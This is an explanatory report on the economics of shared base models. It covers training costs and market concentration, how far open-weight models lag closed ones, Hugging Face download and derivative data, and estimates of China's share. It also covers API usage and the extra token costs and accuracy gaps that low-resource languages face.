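Suppose a base model costs F = $100 million to train, N = 10,000 products are built on it, and adapting it costs a = $5,000 per product. Each product then costs $15,000, including a $10,000 share of the training cost, and all 10,000 cost $150 million in total. Training a separate base model for each product would cost $1 trillion.

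Each product's share of the training cost falls as more products use the model, from $1 million with 100 products to $100 with 1 million. This share equals the cost of adaptation when N = F/a, which is 20,000 products here and 98,000 for a model that cost as much as Grok 4. If the final run is only a tenth of the computing, counting the experiments as well raises F to $1 billion, and each of the 10,000 products costs $105,000.

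F/N is an average that no one is actually charged. A firm that downloads an open-weight model pays only the adaptation cost, a, while the developer has to recover F some other way or write it off. An API customer pays per token, so the formula must also include a running cost. In November 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output. A customer whose product generated a billion tokens a year would have paid $10,000 a year, as much as the customer's share of F in the example.

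### Few suppliers or fierce competition

Korinek and Vipra argue that these costs push the market towards a few suppliers. Pretraining is a large fixed cost and running the model is cheap, so a supplier's average cost falls as it gains customers (an economy of scale). One supplier could always charge less than two, because a second company training an equally good model for the same 10,000 products would double the total training bill. In the example, this would raise the cost per product from $15,000 to $25,000.

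Foundation models also have economies of scope, meaning savings from using one asset for many purposes. The same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so N includes products from every industry. Newcomers also need chips, data and skilled staff, and researchers prefer to work where computing is plentiful. In an earlier version, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. They suggested that governments might have to regulate the developers of these models like public utilities. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

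By November 2024, the market for frontier models had also become competitive. GPT-4 had a clear lead when Vipra and Korinek circulated their first draft. Fourteen months later, 16 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. The top model there had only a 57.7% chance of beating the best model from the fourth-placed company. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

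Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that the price of GPT-4-quality output fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla attributes much of the drop to open-weight models, but it also campaigns for them, and OpenAI's closed rivals were pushing prices down too.

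But low prices don't refute the argument about scale. A company that charges little more than its running costs can't recover F, so somebody else has to pay for training. Epoch AI cites projections that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, when it spent $4.1 billion on training. Its revenue has since grown very fast. A company without that growth, or without investors willing to wait for it, will have to stop training frontier models, and the number of suppliers will fall. The evidence so far supports a weaker form of Vipra and Korinek's distinction. Dozens of organisations can train a good model and only a handful can afford to train the best, but those few compete hard with each other.

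### The access and performance effects

Better chips and methods also make training more efficient. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. More organisations can afford to reach a given level of capability (the access effect), and every organisation, including the richest, can reach a higher level on the same budget (the performance effect).

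Suppose it takes 100 units of computing to train a model with some ability, and a university has 50 units while a leading company has 1,000. If efficiency doubles, training that model takes only 50 units, and the university can do it. But the company can then do what would have taken 2,000 units before. It still has 20 times the university's resources, and it will probably be the first to find any new abilities or dangers that appear at that scale.

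The price of GPT-4-level output has fallen, as the access effect predicts. The performance effect keeps the leaders ahead, and researchers measure that lead by how long ago the best closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag in days on 3 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate, which is based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity.

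| Source | What it measured | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | To October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The same index | From January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | To September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models | 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 2026 | 6–7 months |
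| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |

Epoch AI found that the gap had widened slightly, while the AI Security Institute found that it had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025. All the measurements put the gap at a matter of months, but they compare released models, so any stronger model that a company hasn't released would make the real gap larger.

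A gap of a few months is smaller than the difference in budgets would suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If the computing used for frontier training grows fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth as much should be about 17 months behind (log 10 / log 5 = 1.4 years). Shared efficiency gains would shorten that gap, since repeating last year's results would take less computing. Smaller developers also concentrate more of their computing on a few large runs than company totals suggest, and they learn from the leaders.

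Epoch AI concluded that learning from the leaders probably couldn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The richest companies can copy an open model's methods too. Distillation helps the followers most, perhaps cutting the computing they need several times over, but it works unevenly. When the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a model with 1.5 billion weights, the small model scored 83.9% on one set of maths problems, against R1's 97.3%. On a harder set, from a mathematics competition, it scored 28.9% against 79.8%. The access effect is therefore likely to reach small developers much sooner for routine tasks than for difficult ones.

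Not everyone can run the best open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 TB, and the configuration Mozilla lists for serving it uses at least 64 chips. On the scale Mozilla used, the best open-weight model scored three points below the top model, which is closed. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A small team can rent access to Kimi K3 from a hosting company, but then it depends on a supplier again.

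### Computing power in universities

University researchers are among those with the least computing. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), and only about 10% had access to H100 chips. The survey was small, and some universities have bought newer chips since. The developers of Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-weight model, trained it on 64 chips in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a better-tuned set-up could repeat the run on four chips in 18 days. That is 1,728 chip-hours, or about $3,500 at $2 per chip-hour.

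A university group with eight H100s gets 5,760 chip-hours a month. That is enough to train a model like Pythia-1B three times, or to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model 20 times, using a million examples each time. Training Llama 3 70B would take the group 93 years, and training Grok 4 would take about 3,600 years.

This puts some questions out of reach. The cleanest way to test whether a model's fault comes from a certain part of its training data is to train the model again without that part, which would cost about $13 million per attempt for a model like Llama 3 70B. Large-scale reinforcement learning and abilities that appear only in very large models are also hard to study from the beginning of training. Researchers can examine finished open-weight models, but in 2025 developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, according to Stanford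 HAI. Companies produced 87 of those 95 models. Universities produced one on their own and helped with five more.

Small experiments can also understate the benefit of a new design. Epoch AI points out that some inventions save more computing as models grow, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A university group that tests such a design on a small model may see little benefit and abandon it.

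Some groups have achieved more than their budgets would suggest. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation, trained Olmo 3.1 Think with 32 billion weights, nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4 is thought to have, by choosing and cleaning its data carefully. Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several benchmarks, but Grok 4 did much better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, scoring 92.7% to Olmo's 78.1%.

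## Who builds language systems now, and on whose models?

Most people who build language systems now start from a model that another organisation trained. They include companies, university groups, hobbyists and, increasingly, AI agents. There are far more of them than there were five years ago, but many rely on the same few families of models. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives of the leading open-weight language models came from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. (A derivative is a model that someone made by changing another model's weights.)

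Much of the evidence comes from the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can publish a model's weights or download other people's. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs it, reported that the Hub had grown to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. By the end of November 2026, the Hub had more than 3 million models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). These figures don't include businesses that use a closed model through an API, and there is much less data on them.

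### Who publishes models

Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains that the Hub counts requests for certain files in a model, so one person or automated process can register many downloads. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small model called OPT-125M, which hardly anyone uses.

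*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of this problem. Four of the nine researchers worked at Hugging Face, and the team had the Hub's complete download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. To estimate popularity, they also ignored downloads of any model more than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models.

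Their breakdown by type of developer shows how much ground companies have lost:

| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

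Much of the shift came from image models. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, thousands of people made LoRA adapters and other add-ons for it, many for particular artistic styles. In 2025, models that generate text accounted for only 20.3% of downloads, and models that classify text or turn it into embeddings for another 22.9%, so the 39% in the table can't be read as individuals' share of language systems. The table does show that people with no company behind them can publish models that many others use.

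Most downloaded models are also small. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights, only slightly more than the larger version of BERT from 2018. A few enormous models pulled the mean up to 20.8 billion. Hugging Face says models with hundreds of millions of weights do jobs such as search, tagging and document processing. Work like the complaint-sorting firm's is still a large part of what people do with these models.

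Agents have started to publish too. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, about one in seven new repositories on the Hub came from software that identified itself as an agent. A repository holds the files for one model, dataset or application. This share doesn't show how many of the useful models agents made, because most uploads, whoever makes them, are hardly used. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report that Hugging Face published in August, says that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

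### Intermediaries and undisclosed training data

People often download models from someone other than the developer. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. They quantize the weights (see the section on adaptation) or convert them into a format for a particular program or type of computer.

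Longpre and colleagues compare these intermediaries to cloud providers, because they let many people run models that few could run before. Most of this work is unofficial. According to The AI Wire, the Hub held 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, and Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of them. Users of the other versions rely on Alibaba for training the model and on a third party for rounding its weights.

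Builders also know less than they used to about the data their base models were trained on. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to check 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose developers had both disclosed their training data and made it available. By 2025 the share had dropped to about 39%, and for the first time more downloads went to models with undisclosed data than to models of this kind. Because the share is based on downloads, it could have fallen without any developer changing its policy, if users moved from older, well-documented models to newer ones. Either way, a firm that adapts a model with undisclosed data can't check, for instance, whether its test questions were in the pretraining data.

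The 2,875 models came from lists of the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Hugging Face's March 2026 report attributes the same 49.6% of downloads to just 200 models. This looks like a misreading, and it makes the Hub seem far more concentrated than Longpre and colleagues found.

### Family trees of models

Many derivatives have derivatives of their own. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these lines of descent in a snapshot of all 1.86 million models then on the Hub. People who upload a derivative can tag it with the name of its parent and whether they fine-tuned the parent, quantized it, trained an adapter for it or merged it with another model. Laufer and colleagues followed these tags from child to parent to build family trees.

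One example is a tree of 147 models that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1. IBM's model has 18 direct children, of which 5 are fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, but one of those lines branches repeatedly, and the tree covers five generations. Someone who picks a model from the last generation is using IBM's pretraining plus changes by several other people, who may never have been in contact with IBM or one another.

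Laufer and colleagues studied how similar related models are by comparing their descriptions on the Hub, including licences, languages and tasks. They represented each description as a vector of term frequencies, with more weight for rare terms, and measured the cosine between vectors. Models in the same family had more similar descriptions than random pairs.

Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike, on average, than a parent and its child. Random changes should have the opposite effect, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. So developers must tend to make the same changes. Licences shifted from restrictive to permissive, documentation got shorter and relied more on templates, and support for many languages narrowed to English. Some of the permissive licences departed from the upstream model's terms, so a firm that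 reads only the latest model's licence could miss conditions attached to earlier ones.

These similarities are only between descriptions, though. The study did not compare how the models behave, so it can't show whether child models inherit their parents' mistakes. The trees also depend on uploaders naming the parent model, and only 67% of models had a documentation page, with a median length of 238 words.

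### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. If three suppliers have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

A monopoly scores 1, and n equal suppliers score 1/n. A score of 0.38 is therefore about as concentrated as a market split equally between 2.6 suppliers. Squaring makes the largest shares count most. (Many publications use a scale up to 10,000, on which the example scores 3,800.)

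The result depends on who counts as the supplier. Suppose 100 firms sell complaint-sorting tools and each has 1% of the market. Counted by seller, the index is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, which is very low. Now suppose that 69 of the firms built on Qwen, 11 on Meta's Llama, and two each on ten other families. Counted by base model, the index is

0.69² + 0.11² + 10 × 0.02² = 0.49

which is about what two equal suppliers would give. If 100 more firms entered the market and chose their base models in the same proportions, the first index would halve and the second would stay where it was. A customer comparing the tools would see 200 competitors.

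The shares for Qwen and Llama in this example are real figures from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models released since ChatGPT. Lambert and Brand counted the derivatives uploaded each month, leaving out any with five or fewer downloads and those that merely repackage a model to run on a personal computer. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

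Qwen was not the first family to dominate, however:

| Month | Leading family | Share of new derivatives | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral | 57% | 0.32 |
| August 2024 | Meta's Llama | 44% | 0.19 |
| February 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen | 69% | 0.48 |

The last column gives the lowest value the index could have had that month, since every other model family adds to it. Concentration fell when Llama overtook Mistral, then rose well above its earlier level. Builders have narrowed their choice since 2024, but they have changed their favourite twice in a little over two years. Mistral went from a majority of new derivatives to a small share without any obvious disaster, as its newer models attracted fewer builders than Llama and Qwen did.

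Hugging Face's counts give Qwen a smaller lead. Its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 2.6 times the number for Meta, and 82,506 for Google. Qwen accounts for just over half of the three companies' derivatives. These counts are running totals, so they still include all the Llama derivatives from 2024, whereas Lambert and Brand's 69% covers only one month's additions. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure.

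Qwen is a family of more than 460 models, ranging from under 1 billion weights to hundreds of billions, that Alibaba has released over several generations. Two tools built on "Qwen" may share no weights, although models from the same team probably share much of their training data and many methods. An index that treats the family as a single supplier measures dependence on Alibaba well, but is less suited to measuring how many systems contain the same trained network.

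Longpre and colleagues found less concentration than Lambert and Brand did. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads on the Hub, and the United States had more than 60%. The team reports concentration index values of about 0.3 and 0.6 for 2021, but doesn't make clear which is for developers and which is for countries. The United States' share alone would add at least 0.36 to the country index, so the 0.6 is almost certainly for countries. Both measures fell steeply after 2022 and began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen gained users.

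Even when Longpre and colleagues credited downloads to the original base model, developers outside the top 20 had more than half the market. But this figure includes image, speech and video models, and the team traced the base model only for the most downloaded models, so a repackaged Qwen model with a modest number of downloads would still have been credited to the person who repackaged it. Lambert and Brand's figures are a better guide to language models alone.

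The most popular model family also varies with model size. Qwen had 44% of tracked downloads among models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and DeepSeek had 47% among those with more than 250 billion. Small models get many more downloads because they are cheap to run and developers use them in automated tests. Lambert and Brand correct for this by dividing a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. A week after its release, Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads and the tenth-ranked model had 24,000, for a score of about 7. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. American developers have fewer popular models than Alibaba, but builders still adopt a good American one quickly.

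### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published estimates of how much of the open-weight market belongs to Chinese developers range from about a sixth to nearly three-quarters:

| Source | Period | What the figure covers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | Downloads of new models of every kind | 17.1% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads of language models | 41% |
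| Lambert and Brand | March 2025 to March 2026 | Downloads of about 1,500 leading language models | 62% |
| Lambert and Brand | February 2026 | New derivatives | 70% |
| Lambert and Brand | January 2026 | Tokens from the most used open models on OpenRouter | 72.7% |

The period and coverage in the second row come from DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi*. The 62% is calculated from Lambert and Brand's running totals, which show that Chinese models gained about 1.05 billion downloads in the year, out of 1.70 billion for China, the United States and Europe together. OpenRouter, in the last row, passes customers' requests on to many models.

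The estimates cover different periods, and Chinese models were gaining users throughout, which explains some of the spread. Much more of it comes from how the estimates treat intermediaries. Suppose people download Alibaba's own copies of a Qwen model 20 times, compressed copies of it from a volunteer group outside China 30 times, and an American model 50 times. China's share is 20% if each download is credited to whoever uploaded the file, but 50% if it is credited to whoever trained the base model.

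The 17.1% figure appears to count downloads by uploader, because lmstudio-community, which trains no base models, has the largest share of any developer in the same ranking. In that ranking, 33.8% of downloads were of models from unaffiliated users and 23.8% were of models from international or online groups, so more than half were not assigned to a country. Without those downloads, China has 17.1 / 42.4 = 40% of the remainder and the United States has 37%. Hugging Face's figures for the following February were 41% and 36.5%. The match may be partly luck, because one set of figures covers all kinds of models and the other only language models, but it suggests that the lowest and middle estimates describe much the same market.

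Lambert and Brand's figure is higher because they track only well-known language models from organisations with a known headquarters. This excludes intermediaries, hobbyists and old image and embedding models, many of which are American. They also don't limit the count to one download per user, so automated requests for small Qwen models can inflate China's share.

China leads in every count in the table, but the size of its lead varies, and the absolute numbers vary even more. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. TNW found that Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion for the year so far, a third fewer. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Longpre and colleagues, using stricter rules, counted only 2.2 billion downloads for all models on the Hub over more than five years.

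A heavily used model can also have a low download count. A company might download a model once, copy it to a thousand servers and serve millions of customers. Cloud services keep their own copies, and Chinese developers also distribute models through Alibaba's ModelScope. Download counts are a reasonable guide to which models developers are trying and how that is changing, but they don't measure how many businesses depend on a model or how much they use it.

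### Finished products on other companies' models

Customers often can't tell whose model a finished product uses. A US congressional report of November 2026, prompted mainly by concern about national security, examined how three American companies use Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes the findings, which investigators based on written submissions, documents and briefings.

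Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its proprietary coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's users deal with Anysphere, but much of the model's knowledge comes from Moonshot's pretraining. Unless Anysphere releases the weights, the model won't appear among the derivatives on the Hub, however many programmers use it.

Anysphere used Kimi K2.5 as a base, and Thinking Machines Lab used output from it and other open models in training Inkling. Download counts don't capture either use, and by that measure Kimi K2.5 looks fairly minor. Lambert and Brand counted 11.7 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 108 million for the smallest Qwen3 model.

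The AI Wire reports that most open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organizations released in 2026 started from Chinese models. If so, counting new models by their publisher's nationality overstates the number of independent alternatives.

The home-rental company Airbnb told the investigators that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility", whereas open-weight models gave it full flexibility. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, said it treats a model's output as untrusted and checks the model's files against cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer published, but not what the developer's training put into the weights.

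All three companies said they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. According to the congressional report, American models accessed through an API can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. This excludes the cost of running an open-weight model on one's own machines, and a cheaper model loses some of its price advantage if it needs more tokens for the same job.

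The price gap is smaller for whole tasks. In one software engineering test, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average of $3.99 each, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41 each, so GLM-5.3 was still about 70% cheaper per task. On a set of scientific tasks, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63%, and most of the open models tested scored below 10%. A firm that sells a coding tool has a good reason to build on an open-weight model, while one that sells research software may have to pay for a closed one.

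### Builders who use an API

The complaint-sorting firm that sends each complaint to a closed model doesn't download or upload anything on the Hub, so thousands of such firms could start up without changing the Hub's figures. The best available evidence about them comes from companies that handle requests to models, and those companies' figures differ widely.

Longpre and colleagues cite November 2025 research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that found closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. These shares imply that customers paid nearly five times as much per unit of use for closed models (95/80 divided by 5/20). 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform for building and hosting web applications, in June 2026. Uren reports that in August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of the tokens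 that American customers requested through OpenRouter.

Open models were gaining users over this period, but these figures don't form a trend, because each service has different customers. OpenRouter suits developers who want to compare many models and switch between them. A bank that has settled on one closed model will probably buy it directly from the developer or through its usual cloud provider, so its use won't appear in OpenRouter's data. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter for their study but rejected it, partly because its figures lean towards models that have no API elsewhere. The data also undercounts open-weight models, because no router records their use on private machines. The 60% is best read as a sign that many price-conscious developers have moved to open models.

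Token counts also measure the volume of work, which is a poor guide to the number of builders. Sorting 10,000 complaints of 100 tokens each takes about a million tokens, and a coding agent can use that many in one session. One software company may therefore account for more tokens than hundreds of small firms.

Counts of companies can overstate how many build language systems. Hugging Face reports that more than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts on the Hub in March 2026. An account doesn't show that a company has built anything, let alone that customers use it.

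Academic researchers lean much more clearly towards open weights. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading machine-learning conferences, papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one. Researchers often need to inspect or change a model's weights, and API prices matter more on a university budget. Governments have a further reason to use open-weight models, since they can run them on computers in their own country. Some governments, such as South Korea's, are paying for national base models.

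API customers can switch models much faster than builders who have fine-tuned one. Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures for the ten most used open models on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had up to 75.6% of open-model tokens in June 2025, but DeepSeek's share fell to 31.1% by January 2026. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, released an open-weight model in December 2025 and had 27.2% within weeks. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero in seven months, where zero means that none of its models made the top ten.

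A firm that relies on prompts can switch models by editing a line of its program and retesting its prompts, but a firm that has fine-tuned a model has to repeat the training on the new one and evaluate the result. This may be one reason why developers of new derivatives have settled on Qwen while OpenRouter's customers keep switching models.

Many businesses now use several models at once. According to 龙, the bank UBS estimated in June 2026 that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. A common method is routing, in which a program sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The complaint-sorting firm could run a small Qwen model on its own server for routine complaints and send the ambiguous ones to a closed model that costs $25 per million output tokens. If the closed model became too expensive, the firm could replace it and keep the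 rest of the system. But if most of its competitors also used Qwen for routine complaints, they would all rely on Alibaba for most of their decisions.

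## Does a shared base model serve languages with little training data?

A shared base model serves languages with little training data, such as Khmer and Fijian, less well than English. It was trained on little text in these languages, so it is less accurate in them. Its tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) also usually splits them into more pieces, which often makes the model more expensive to use. Further training can recover a good part of the lost accuracy, but the tokenizer is much harder to fix.

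### Little text to learn from

A language that rarely appears in the pretraining data has little effect on the model's weights. English makes up about 41% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and Fijian about 0.0001%. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had 53 models translate English sentences into another language and back, and then had three models judge how much of the meaning survived. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Across 29 languages, the score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. Maltese scored 0.74 despite a tiny share, perhaps because the European Union produces many careful translations into its official languages, including Maltese.

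The gap between languages with few resources and those with many is narrowing. The average score for the ten languages with the fewest resources rose from 0.33 with the oldest models in the test, from 2024, to 0.51 with the newest, from mid-2026. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on these languages. Scores for well-resourced languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85 over the same period.

Tests of knowledge show large gaps too. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages, and scores in the African languages averaged 30 percentage points lower. The gap for OpenAI's o1, the best of the 11, was 15 points. *HealMed* (2026) reports that proprietary models averaged 79–84% on medical questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while open and specialised medical models averaged at most 60%. A clinic that wants to run a model on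 its own computers may therefore have to accept much worse answers in Zulu.

Strong results in English are a poor guide to how much worse a model performs in other languages. Of the five models in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had both the highest English score and the largest drop in other languages. Users may not notice the drop. In a small, 50-question test, *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) found that eight models were 14–17 points less accurate in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English, but still wrote fluently. Telling the models to reason in English and then translate helped some by 2–4 points, but did not help those trained mainly on English.

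### Why the same sentence costs more

A developer fixes the tokenizer's vocabulary before pretraining starts. The usual method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full. Common English words become single tokens. A Khmer letter takes three bytes, which may never merge if the sample contained hardly any Khmer.

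Researchers measure the result with the token premium, which is the number of tokens in a translation divided by the number in the English original. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, calculated it for professional translations of 1,997 sentences from English news:

| Language | OpenAI o200k | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
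| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The tokenizer from Mistral, a French company, is the best of the five for French and by far the worst for Khmer.

Suppose the complaint-sorting firm opens an office in Cambodia, and its complaints split into tokens at the same rates as Serval's news sentences. A complaint that takes 100 tokens in English takes 1,432 in Khmer with Mistral's tokenizer and 243 with that of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. At the same price per token, the Khmer complaint costs 14 times as much as the English one on Mistral's model. It also fills more of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can work with at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds 1,280 of the English complaints, but 526 of the Khmer ones with Gemma 3 and 89 with Mistral.

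Long conversations can also cross a price threshold sooner in some languages than in others. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $4 once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation of an agent that resends its whole history at every turn, the French version reached the higher price at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41.

Premiums compare languages only within one tokenizer. The current Claude tokenizer splits the English sentences into about 84,000 tokens, while the others produce 52,000–54,000, so a buyer should compare the price of a whole document.

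Some open-weight models have especially high tokenization premiums for these languages. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a premium for Bengali of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. But Gemma, which is also open-weight, has the lowest premiums for Hindi and Khmer in Serval's table, so a builder can avoid much of the premium by choosing a base model whose tokenizer suits the language.

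Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, estimates that a service handling a million queries a month on GPT-5 would pay about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. These estimates rest on tokens per word, and languages fit different amounts of meaning into a word. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, used the same tokenizer on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, comparing whole texts:

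| Language | Premium per word (Somide) | Premium for the whole text (Câmara) |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 7.36 | 6.76 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 3.14 |

The two used different texts, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, Somide's bill looks about right for Amharic, too high for Zulu and too low for Yoruba.

A developer could prevent much of this when building the tokenizer. Serval trained small tokenizers on mixtures of English and French. The premium fell from about 1.8 with no French in the sample to 1.17 with 25% French. More French than that helped little and made English less efficient. A balanced sample wouldn't make all languages equal, though. Arnett (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 tokenizers on one language each, and premiums still varied widely. Vocabulary size and the rules for splitting text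 before merging also mattered.

Changing the tokenizer later is difficult because the model has learned a separate list of numbers for each token. New tokens need new lists and more training before they are useful. The savings can also be modest. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

Poor tokenization may also make models less accurate, but the evidence for this is less clear. Lundin and colleagues compared accuracy with tokens per word for ten models and five subjects. More tokens per word went with lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, but only 12 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Poorly tokenized languages also tend to have little training text, and the study can't separate their effects.

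### How far further training closes the gap

Continued pretraining, which resumes next-token prediction on new text, can help a great deal. For *AfriqueLLM* (2026), Yu, Xu and colleagues collected 26 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages, with some English, French, Portuguese, Arabic, code and mathematics. They used versions of this mixture to train several open-weight models further:

| Base model | African languages, before | African languages, after | English, before | English, after |
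|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

The African scores include a translation test that has no English equivalent. Without it, Qwen 3 14B's gap between English and the African languages shrinks from about 40 points to 16, and a small part of the reduction comes from the fall in its English score.

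Qwen 3 was the worst in African languages before extra training and gained the most from it, so the base model that already handles a language best isn't always the best one to adapt. However, Gemma 3 27B scored 60.7 with no extra training, so a team with the hardware to run a larger model could have got most of the benefit by switching to it.

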